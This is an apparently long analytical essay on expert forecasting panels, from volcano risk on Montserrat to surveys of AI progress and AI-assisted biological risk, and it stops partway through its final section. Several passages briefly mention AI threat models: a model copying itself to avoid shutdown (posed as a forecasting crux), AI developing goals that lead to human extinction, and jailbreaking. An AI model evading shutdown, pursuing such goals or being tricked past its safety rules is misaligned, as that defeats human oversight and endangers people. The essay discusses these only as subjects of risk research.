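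The societal risk curves included uncertainty bounds, which puts them near the top of Paté-Cornell's scale of risk assessments. They also helped officials compare policies. In May 2003, analysts drew one curve for the existing evacuation zone and another for a larger zone to show how much risk the extension would remove. The authorities particularly liked a chart that showed individual risks from the volcano on the same scale as everyday hazards and dangerous jobs.

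The committee published a summary of four or five pages and a full technical report within a few weeks of each assessment, much sooner than SAGE did in early 2020.

The influence of the committee's risk estimates on decisions is harder to show. The observatory gave the day-to-day advice and recommended changes to the hazard level, the main trigger for restrictions. The authorities set the boundaries of the closed zones and never formally told the committee why. Nobody had set a tolerable level of risk, so no estimate would automatically lead to an evacuation. Aspinall and Wadge conclude that few, if any, decisions can be traced directly to specific committee advice, although most were consistent with it.

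They also report that several later flows travelled further towards populated areas and could easily have hurt people if officials had not updated the access restrictions. The volcano killed nobody between June 1997 and the end of their account in 2014. This is good evidence that the restrictions were useful, but little evidence about whether the probabilities were accurate, since a cautious official could have closed the same areas without estimating any probabilities.

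### How the classical model weights experts

The classical model gives more weight to experts who have judged their own uncertainty well on seed questions. On Montserrat, these included questions about the percentage of deaths that pyroclastic flows had caused worldwide and the published cost of a well-known evacuation. Experts did not need to know the answers, because the questions tested how well they could estimate such quantities and say how unsure they were.

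For each question, the expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. The expert thinks the true answer has a 5% chance of being below the 5th percentile, a 50% chance of being below the 50th, and a 5% chance of being above the 95th. These percentiles divide the possible answers into four ranges. If the expert is well calibrated, then over many questions about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers should fall in these ranges, from lowest to highest.

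Suppose two experts, Clara and David, answer ten seed questions. Eight of the true answers fall between Clara's 5th and 95th percentiles, but only three fall between David's. To turn this into a calibration score, the organisers first measure how far the observed shares, *s*, are from the expected shares, *p*:

I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

They multiply the result by twice the number of seed questions, which is 20 here. For a well-calibrated expert answering independent questions, this statistic roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard curve for judging whether counts differ from expectation by more than chance would explain. The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would do at least this badly by chance.

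| | Expected | Clara | David |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers below the 5th percentile | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Between the 5th and 50th | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Between the 50th and 95th | 4.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Above the 95th percentile | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Statistic | 0 | 0.89 | 21.1 |
| **Calibration score** | **1** | **0.83** | **0.0001** |

Clara's score is the highest possible with ten questions, because an answer can't be split between ranges. David's score means that a well-calibrated expert would do this badly about once in 10,000 attempts.

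The information score measures how narrow an expert's ranges are, like the sharpness of a forecast. For each question, the organisers take an interval slightly wider than the range of all the experts' answers. They usually treat every value in it as equally likely, or use a logarithmic scale if the answers differ by orders of magnitude. An expert whose percentiles are close together within that interval gets a high score. Overconfident people tend to score high, so suppose David scores 1.5 and Clara 0.5.

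Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score. Clara's product is about 0.41 and David's is about 0.00015, so she gets roughly 2,800 times his weight. If Clara puts the chance of a large dome collapse at 10% and David at 60%, their weighted forecast is 10%, compared with 35% for a simple average. David's narrow ranges hardly help him, because information scores seldom differ by more than a factor of three, while calibration scores can differ by more than a factor of 10,000.

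The organisers can also set a cut-off and give no weight to experts whose calibration score is below it. The software can score the combined forecast on the seed questions, as if it came from one more expert, and choose the cut-off that gives the best score. David would almost certainly be excluded. According to Aspinall, the theory requires a cut-off but doesn't determine its value, and people who commission studies often dislike excluding experts. In a British study of dam safety, the analysts chose settings that kept at least six of the eleven experts.

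Aspinall uses the scores of more than 70 scientists who worked on Montserrat to show how much such choices matter. With the standard settings, the highest weight was 48,000 times the lowest. Organisers can reduce this gap by scoring experts as if they had answered fewer seed questions, which makes the calibration test less severe. When Aspinall cut the effective number of questions to a third, the highest weight was 27 times the lowest. The same change would reduce Clara's weight to between four and five times David's, and raise their combined forecast from 10% to 19%.

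Aspinall says that participants find the milder weights easier to accept, and that the resulting ranges reflect more of the group's disagreement. Both are reasonable considerations, but neither is evidence that 19% is a better forecast than 10%. A panel that uses this method should report the setting it chose and how the answer changes under other settings.

The seed questions are a more basic weakness. The team wrote them hastily in the first weeks of the crisis and was still scoring people on them almost ten years later. Someone who can estimate the cost of a past evacuation may not be good at judging a growing lava dome. Aspinall accepts that this kind of scoring is harder to justify in volcanology than in weather forecasting.

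### How the forecasts did

A typical question in *Some Case Histories of Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, 2013) was how likely it was, under current conditions, that the first significant development in the next year would be new lava coming out. The committee estimated 34%, with a range from 6% to 66%. This is a very wide range for a group that had studied the volcano for years. It may have reflected their real uncertainty, but a single yes-or-no outcome can't show whether it was too wide.

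Aspinall and Wadge compared 110 of the committee's probabilities with what happened. They used the Brier skill score, which is positive if a forecast has a better Brier score than a baseline, here an "uninformed" forecast. According to Aspinall's slides, the score was positive for 84 of the 110 forecasts (76%) and for 61 of the 75 about life-threatening events (81%, although both the slides and the chapter print 83%). Aspinall and Wadge add that no hazard had surprised the scientists or been larger or more intense than their scenarios allowed for.

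This is a much better record than most risk panels can show, and it suggests that the committee knew something useful about the volcano. But the share of positive scores can be misleading for rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance to each of ten dangers, the baseline gives 10%, and one of them happens. The forecaster beats the baseline on nine of the ten, yet has a slightly worse average Brier score (0.0925 against 0.0900) because of the one large miss. The average score across all 110 forecasts would be more informative than the number of positive scores. Aspinall and Wadge were also assessing a process they had helped to run.

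Some of the 14 unsuccessful life-critical forecasts concerned important threats to life, and Aspinall takes this as a sign that the committee was cautious. If members raised their probabilities out of caution, they were mixing their estimate of the danger with a judgment of how much risk was acceptable. Officials who then added their own safety margin would have counted the caution twice. A panel should give the probability it believes and leave the safety margin to the officials.

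The committee could build up this record only because it kept asking about definite events within a fixed period, usually a year. Each forecast eventually had an outcome, and officials could compare this year's risk with last year's without wondering whether a new method had caused the difference. However, one-year forecasts made every six months overlap, so a single collapse may settle two of them, and 110 such forecasts are weaker evidence than 110 independent ones. Aspinall and Wadge also warn that a major event makes the existing probabilities out of date, so the panel has to redo the assessment.

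### Does performance weighting help?

The Montserrat record shows that the forecasts had some skill, but not that unequal weights were the reason, since a simple average of the same experts' estimates might have done just as well. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, tested the weights on 33 other studies that used the classical model between 2006 and March 2015, on subjects including invasive carp in Lake Erie and the future of ice sheets. They left out the Montserrat data because the same people appeared on panel after panel, and their analysis needed independent groups.

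Most of these studies asked about quantities that nobody would observe for a long time, if ever, so Colson and Cooke had to compare the weighting methods on the seed questions. When they set the weights and tested them on the same questions, performance weighting had a better combined score (calibration times information) than equal weighting in 32 of the 33 studies. That is not very surprising, because they had used the answers to those questions to set the weights.

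Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested how well the method did on questions not used to set the weights. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others and checked the combined forecast against the missing question. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 9 of the 14 studies he examined. This was weak evidence of an advantage, because performance weighting would win at least nine times about a fifth of the time if the two methods were equally good.

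Cooke replies that removing one question biases the test against performance weighting. Suppose one expert thinks a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another thinks 20%. After five heads and five tails, they deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. If a tester removes one of the tails, the expert who favours heads gets four times the other's weight, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. If the tester removes a head instead, the missing head also gets a 32% chance. Performance weighting looks poor because each removal shifts weight towards the expert who thought the missing result less likely.

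This shows a flaw in Clemen's test but doesn't show that performance weighting works. To test that, Colson and Cooke split each study's seed questions in every possible way into one group for setting the weights and another for testing them. When they used 80% of the questions to set the weights, performance weighting did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by luck about once in a thousand times. Averaged over all the splits, it did better in 23, so the advantage doesn't depend entirely on the choice of 80%.

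Clemen was still right to worry. The typical combined score for performance weighting was 3.4 times that of equal weighting on the questions used to set the weights, but only 1.4 times on new questions. Its calibration score was about three quarters that of equal weighting, and it scored higher overall only because its forecasts were about twice as informative. Performance weighting therefore gave narrower but less reliable ranges, and whether that is a good trade depends on the decision. An engineer choosing a design may want the narrower range, while an official planning for the worst case may prefer the wider one.

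Aspinall's slides include a case where the choice of weighting made a large difference. Six experts estimated how many deaths to attribute to the health effects Kuwait claimed after the first Gulf War, and their best estimates ranged from 13 to 2,874. Equal weighting gave 82 deaths, with a 90% range of 18 to 400. Performance weighting gave 35, with a range of 16 to 54. Nobody knows the true number, so nobody can say which method did better. The United Nations commission that heard the claim rejected the elicitation because it was "not actual data".

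Clemen also asked whether the weights encourage experts to give their honest opinion on every question. They may not when there are few questions. An expert whose ranges caught all ten true answers, five on each side of the median, would get a calibration score of 0.55, lower than Clara's 0.83. Someone who understood this could try to raise their calibration score by giving eight very safe ranges and two absurd ones, although the wide ranges would lower their information score. Aspinall replies that, in the long run, experts get the highest expected score only by stating what they believe. Ten questions is a small number for a long-run argument, but most experts on a panel probably have little interest in gaming the score.

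A panel that does well on seed questions can also still rely on a false premise. Aspinall describes virus researchers who used the classical model to estimate how many people carried XMRV, a newly reported virus. Their weighted estimate for the United States was one person in 279, with a range of one in 12 to one in 305,500. Other scientists later concluded that the reported infections came from laboratory contamination. The seed questions tested how the experts judged uncertainty, so they could not reveal that the shared assumption about human infection was wrong.

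Performance weighting seems most useful when some members of a panel are well calibrated and many are not, which may be common. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of the individual experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate. In their 2017 paper, performance weighting had a larger advantage over equal weighting in studies whose best expert had a good calibration score. The evidence favours performance weighting if the organisers can write roughly ten relevant seed questions, and they can test it on held-out questions before relying on it. Otherwise, equal weighting is a sensible default.

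### Why Montserrat was a favourable setting

The panel had to forecast only one volcano, so what its members learned from one dome collapse was relevant to the next. The observatory monitored earthquakes, gas and ground movement continuously, which gave the panel new evidence before each meeting. The volcano was also active often enough to test the members' judgement. In *An overview of the eruption of Soufrière Hills Volcano, Montserrat*, Wadge, Voight and colleagues count five phases of lava extrusion between November 1995 and February 2010, separated by pauses of different lengths.

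It also helped that the committee was permanent, because it could keep its questions and methods the same and revisit its old forecasts. It was separate from the observatory, so its members could think about the coming year while the observatory's staff dealt with that day's activity. A new panel would have needed a trained facilitator, time to teach the members about subjective probability, and a set of seed questions. Aspinall estimates that a typical study using the method takes between one person-month and one person-year of work in total, although teams can compress it in a volcanic crisis.

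Even on Montserrat, the panel's track record is strongest for the kinds of event that happened repeatedly. No event was larger than those in the panel's scenarios, and 110 forecasts over a few eruptive phases are too few to tell whether an estimated 1% chance of a catastrophic blast should have been 0.3% or 3%.

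## Forecasting panels on AI progress, 2022 to 2026

Unlike the scientists on Montserrat, people who forecast AI catastrophes have no past events to check their forecasts against, so researchers also ask them about nearer-term outcomes, such as AI scores on mathematics tests. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist Philip Tetlock helped lead the Good Judgment Project, has done this in a large tournament and then in a monthly survey. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director says that people who debate AI policy already rely on forecasts, usually without stating them. The institute wanted to record these forecasts as numbers. Karger accepts that experts and superforecasters might both be wrong.

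### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast threats to humanity such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Some of the 172 questions would have answers within about two years, while others concerned 2100. According to Williams, who wrote up the biological questions with the institute, participants first made forecasts alone, and the organisers encouraged them to write down their reasons. Teams then discussed the forecasts and wrote a page with the best argument for the team's median, the case for higher and lower figures, and the points still in dispute. Participants gave their final forecasts after this discussion.

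Forecasting tournaments usually reward accuracy, but forecasts about 2100 can't be scored in time to award prizes. The Forecasting Research Institute instead offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted what other participants would forecast. According to its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute was testing whether these skills are early signs of a reliable long-range forecaster.

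| Median probability by 2100, from any cause | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (at least 10% of people die within five years) | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 6% | 1% |

The groups differed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that impartial reasoners' forecasts would have moved closer together during four months of discussion. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm their existing views, which is easier when no result will prove them wrong for decades. They report in support that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and overestimated how worried the others were. But an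 impartial forecaster who believes that AI will become dangerous only when it is far more capable would also give ordinary short-term forecasts and extreme long-term ones.

Some participants had a simpler explanation, which was that discussing hard questions through written comments was slow. One recalled that replies often took more than a week to arrive, long enough to forget the details. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

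Participants who best predicted the others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every catastrophic risk. This is weak evidence that the lower estimates were right, because after the dropouts, superforecasters outnumbered experts by nearly two to one. A participant who shared the superforecasters' views could predict the others' forecasts well by assuming that everyone else shared them too.

The institute recruited some of the experts through organisations that work on existential risk. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Williams therefore warns against treating the biological experts as representative of their field.

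The form of the question may also affect estimates. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds ("1 in ...") than when they answered in percentages. An institute employee thought that the format would affect experts and superforecasters less, but nobody had tested this. A panel that estimates very small probabilities should ask in both forms and report any difference.

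### What divided the worried from the unworried

In April and May 2023, the institute tried a more intensive discussion with 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI. The 11 sceptics were mostly superforecasters. The 11 concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other effective altruists. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

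Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, examined several possible causes of the disagreement between the sceptics and the concerned group. They found moderate evidence against simple misunderstanding as a cause, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. However, one reader noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's first point, that humanity's survival requires many things to go right.

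Different expectations about the next few years explained little of the disagreement between the sceptics and the concerned group. The participants looked for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but would take a demonstration seriously, and the concerned group would worry less if years passed without one. Rosenberg and colleagues expected one of the top cruxes to narrow the 22.7-point gap between the groups by only 1.2 percentage points. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were weak cruxes.

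The groups also agreed that AI would probably become very powerful. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would happen next:

- how long AI would take to get far beyond human ability in everything relevant
- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction
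- whether killing every human would remain difficult even for an advanced AI
- how well society would respond to the danger

The concerned group gave a median date of 2045 for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics gave 2450. The groups were much closer on the probability of AI causing severe harm within the next thousand years, which they put at 40% and 30% respectively. Severe harm included extinction and large falls in population or wellbeing.

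Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the dispute to broader views of the world. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the many species that died out after more intelligent humans arrived, and they put more trust in arguments with several theoretical steps. One reader suspected special pleading unless the concerned group reasons the same way about other subjects. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with history has to use theory, because there are no precedents. The study covered only AI, so it can't settle this disagreement.

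### How the tournament's early forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute analysed them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and summarised the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more.

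| What AI systems achieved | Probability superforecasters gave it | Probability experts gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
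| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

If the four outcomes are scored as yes-or-no questions, these probabilities give a Brier score of about 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. Someone who said 50% every time would have done better, scoring 0.25. But the four outcomes are related, so one mistaken belief about how fast language models would improve could explain all the errors.

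The experts' advantage did not extend to climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress and the experts' median forecasts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the experts had expected $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public.

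Individual participants' forecasts were no more accurate than assuming no change or extending the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was considerably more accurate, but there was still no evidence that it beat extending the trend. The institute notes that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly, which favours these simple methods. A panel on AI progress should still publish a trend line beside its own forecast, so readers can see how far the experts depart from it and ask why.

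Forecasters' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk from AI, so these results don't support claims that better forecasters are more or less worried about AI than others. However, the test could easily have missed a modest relationship, because it used only 38 questions from several fields and scores differed little between the groups.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

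A five-month tournament whose report appeared nine months later is too slow for a field that changes every few months. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year survey. Panellists answer new questions roughly every month. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists the second wave's respondents as 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks, along with 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

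The waves have covered science, robotics, the economy, security and AI research itself. Some questions ask for a quantity on a given date, such as a test score at the end of 2026. Others ask for the probability of an event, the year it will happen, or a forecast that assumes slow or rapid progress in AI. Wave 2 closed on 15 September 2025, and the institute published it eight weeks later. Wave 8 closed on 11 May 2026 and appeared three weeks later, on 2 June. That is fast for a survey of this size, but too slow for a developer that must decide within days whether to release a model.

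Surveying the same people again can show whether they are changing their minds, which is harder to tell from separate surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the example of two surveys of AI researchers, in which the median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2061 in 2018 and 2047 in 2023. The shift could be a response to progress, or another case of experts placing AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever someone asks.

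LEAP asked its panellists twice, nine months apart, how important AI would be in 2040, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. On the question's scale, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). About three quarters of the panellists changed their answers by no more than one point.

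Two disputes show how summaries of survey results can mislead. The institute asked panellists what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each of its scenarios (slow, moderate and rapid progress) as the best description of events. It then reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the probability that rapid progress would happen. *A major flaw* (2025) points out that these are different quantities. A panellist who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid, would answer 23%. The institute corrected its report and its post. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (February 2026), Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, argued that another summary, in a post by the institute, made superforecasters sound more confident than the full report did that AI would soon beat them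 at forecasting.

In Wave 8, the institute asked for the chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, using a demanding definition. The experts' median answer was 80%, and their median date, assuming this happens, was 2050. Together, these medians imply about a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), so the panel did not think AGI more likely than not by then.

### Forecasts that events overtook

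In late 2025, LEAP panellists forecast the best score AI models would get on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed on 20 December. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

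A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 hard problems, so the apparent four years of progress in a few weeks may partly reflect luck. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems, while GPT-5.2 solved five. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in twenty, and a lucky score is more likely when many models take the test. The experts' forecast for 2026 was too low on the question they had answered, but the result is weaker evidence of how far they had misjudged the models' general ability.

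A second forecast concerned METR's time horizon, which measures the length of software task a model can complete by how long a human expert would need. When Wave 8 opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours. For the end of the year, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This passed the public's forecast and nearly reached the other two, with more than seven months left in the year.

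The median expert expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours in 2030. METR's 50% horizon doubled a little less than twice a year between 2019 and 2025. At a similar pace, the 80% horizon would reach eight hours in autumn 2027 if it started from 1.5 hours, or in early 2027 if it started from the Mythos result. The median expert was therefore predicting a sharp slowdown, which had not begun by May but may still come.

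People who work with these measurements every day have made similar mistakes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR employee reports that forecasts made only a month earlier already looked much too conservative. The same forecaster later thought AI had disproved another prediction, that it would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, but according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), that case is more ambiguous than it first seemed.

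Precise wording can make a forecast look less accurate than it was. In Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models. The order did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. That distinction would probably have mattered much less to an official who wanted to know whether governments would intervene.

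### From missed benchmarks to estimates of risk

If experts keep underestimating what AI can do, they may also be underestimating the danger, depending on how they arrived at their risk estimates. Suppose an expert uses the formula from Wisakanto and colleagues, which multiplies the chances of capability, misuse and harm. If the expert puts these at 25%, 10% and 20%, the risk is 0.5%. If the capability then arrives, its chance becomes 100% and the risk rises to 2%. But if the expert had already given the capability a 90% chance, its arrival would raise the risk only from 1.8% to 2%.

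The sceptics in the 2023 discussion already expected very powerful AI by 2100. Faster progress on benchmarks gives them good reason to raise their risk estimates for the next few years, but less reason to change their estimate for the whole century, unless AI would also be more dangerous if it arrived earlier.

Many LEAP panellists think it does. In Wave 9, they estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years. The slow scenario was a world where AI is merely a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers:

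| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before one this large occurred.

These figures roughly limit how much the benchmark errors should change an expert's risk estimate. An expert who considers only these two scenarios and gives the rapid one a 20% chance should put the risk by 2100 at 3.6%. Raising that chance to 60% gives a risk of 6.8%, and certainty gives 10%. That is a large increase, but 10% is still well below the concerned group's 2023 estimate of 20%, which was for an even worse outcome. Most of that gap must come from beliefs about what powerful AI would do and how people would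 respond.

The inference works only if the tests that experts misjudged measure abilities that matter for harm. A model's gold medal in mathematics is weak evidence that an attacker could use it to disable a hospital. The experts' estimates for each scenario must also be about right or too low. They could be wrong in either direction, because a model can succeed on a test long before people use the ability widely. The tournament's participants underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of green hydrogen, which needs factories and buyers. Harm from AI may also face practical obstacles, so people who underestimate the models' abilities could still overestimate the damage.

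Forecasts of actual harm would test this more directly, and LEAP has begun to collect them. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the public 35%. If such an event happens, experts think it has an even chance of coming by 2035, which implies roughly a 31% chance of one by then. Forecasts of cybercrime losses can be checked sooner. Losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025, and for 2026 the median expert expected $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid.

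## Expert forecasts of AI-assisted biological risk

Shortly before LEAP began, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a survey on the risk that AI models would make it easier for people to cause an epidemic. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was in 2028. They also asked how that likelihood would change if AI gained certain abilities. The experts expected most of these abilities between 2030 and 2040, but AI already had at least one of them when the study came out in July 2025.

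### The panel and its estimates

For its study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 46 experts from top-ranked molecular biology laboratories, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, major workshops on AI and biosecurity, and biosecurity think tanks. Of these, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 in biosecurity only, and 8 in laboratory biology only. The institute chose the superforecasters for their results in geopolitical tournaments.

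Participants estimated the risk for 2028 without any special assumption about AI. They also estimated it for thirteen scenarios, each of which assumed that AI had shown a particular ability in the first quarter of 2026. Some questions then added safeguards. The median expert gave these answers:

| What the experts assumed | Risk of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (the baseline) | 0.3% |
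| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The experts estimated that two kinds of safeguards would together remove about 90% of the added risk. First, developers would keep the weights of their most advanced models private and protect the models against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules). Second, major economies would require companies that make custom DNA and other nucleic acids to screen their customers and orders.

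Cutting the risk from 1.25% to 0.4% would save at least 850 lives a year on average (0.85% of 100,000, the minimum death toll in the question). An official can weigh that against the cost of screening.

The estimates are too rough for comparisons between scenarios. An AI that helped half of all non-experts make a live virus would be far more alarming than one that answered difficult questions about virology, yet the experts' median risk estimate for it was slightly lower. Several other abilities also raised the median by about as much as the virology test did. The experts may have taken each scenario as a sign that AI was improving much faster than they expected, and raised their estimates by a similar amount each time.

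### What the virology test measures

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, developed the Virology Capabilities Test with the Center for AI Safety. The Center for AI Safety's *An Expert Virology Benchmark* describes it as a test of how well an AI system can troubleshoot complex laboratory procedures. Expert virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions in their own areas, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44% on the whole test.

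According to TIME, biosecurity specialists have long considered troubleshooting one of the main obstacles for a terrorist group trying to make a biological weapon. But the test involves no laboratory work, and its developers left out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives another AI model's results on part of the test, therefore treats it as a measure of virology knowledge rather than the ability to carry out an attack.

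A high score on a biorisk evaluation doesn't show that a beginner could follow the model's advice, get the materials or avoid the police. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concludes that nobody can be sure what high scores on these evaluations mean for biological risk.

### How a panel can answer in advance

A panel that makes conditional forecasts can do most of its work before a model passes a test for dangerous capabilities. The organisers describe a test result precisely, the experts estimate the risk if it occurs, and officials keep the estimate until somebody reports that result. The experts don't have to know when the result will occur. Officials can also decide in advance which safeguards they will require if it does.

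A conditional forecast also shows how much an estimate depends on beliefs about timing. The baseline is an average over futures in which AI passes the test by early 2026 and futures in which it doesn't. If *p* is the chance that it passes and *r* is the risk in 2028 if it doesn't, then an expert who gives the two median answers should believe that:

0.3% = *p* × 1.5% + (1 − *p*) × *r*

Since *r* can't be negative, *p* can't be more than 20%. If this expert thinks the chance of passing is 5%, then *r* is about 0.24%. Anyone who gave both answers therefore had to think an early pass unlikely, and when a model did pass, the 0.3% was out of date for that person. (The two medians may come from different experts, so the equation need not hold exactly for the whole group.)

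The 1.5% is the estimated risk if AI passes the test by early 2026. In that case, AI has probably also improved in other ways, such as at planning or designing molecules, so the figure is not an estimate of the danger from virology advice alone. A developer that stopped its model from answering virology questions would not necessarily bring the risk back to 0.3%.

### An error of more than five years

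The institute collected the answers between December 2024 and February 2025. Most participants thought AI would not match the best of five teams of virologists on the test until after 2030. Williams and colleagues then compared AI models with human teams and found that o3 had matched the top team by April 2025. Both the experts and the superforecasters had expected this to take at least five years, but it took only a few months. AI models had probably also come to perform strongly on long written questions about biological threats.

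Participants had little evidence to base their forecasts on. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, found that the top score on the text-only part of the test more than quadrupled between models released in November 2022 and models released in April 2025. A forecaster who had seen that trend would probably have expected an earlier date. But SecureBio did not announce its results until April, and TIME reports that the participants did not know its researcher Seth Donoughe, a co-author of the survey, was testing AI systems for this ability. Organisers who ask a panel to forecast a date should first show its members the latest scores, including unpublished ones if possible.

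The mistake about timing would have mattered for advice tied to a date, but not for advice tied to a capability. Suppose that in February 2025 the panel had told a government to have DNA screening in place by 2030, because AI would reach expert level at about that time. The government might reasonably have scheduled the law for 2029, and by April it would have been years behind. If the panel had instead advised the government to require screening once a model matched the top team, the government would have known to act when the April result came out.

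Advice tied to a capability works only if someone tests each new model soon after it is ready and a government can act on the result. If officials start drafting a law only after a model passes the test, the safeguards may arrive years late. Officials also need some idea of timing to decide when to prepare, and the survey suggests preparing for much earlier dates than the median expert expects.

The timing error also casts some doubt on the 1.5%. Experts who thought AI couldn't pass the test until the 2030s may have assumed that only an extremely capable system could pass it. If o3 was less capable in other respects than the system they imagined, they could reasonably put the risk below 1.5% after learning that o3 had passed. TIME's headline, that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely, applied the experts' estimate for a hypothetical model to a real one. The institute planned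 to survey the same experts again to see whether they would raise their estimates as they had said they would. Until they answer, a government can use the 1.5% as a provisional estimate.

### Why waiting cannot check the estimate

Nobody can check these estimates by seeing what happens in 2028. If no such epidemic occurs, forecasts of 0.3% and 1.5% will both get almost perfect Brier scores. Even fifty years of observation would barely help. If the risk stayed at 0.3% a year, the chance of no epidemic in fifty years would be 0.997^50, or 86%. At 1.5% a year, it would still be 47%.

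The last column of this table shows what a reader should believe after a quiet period, if they started out thinking 0.3% and 1.5% were equally likely to be the true rate:

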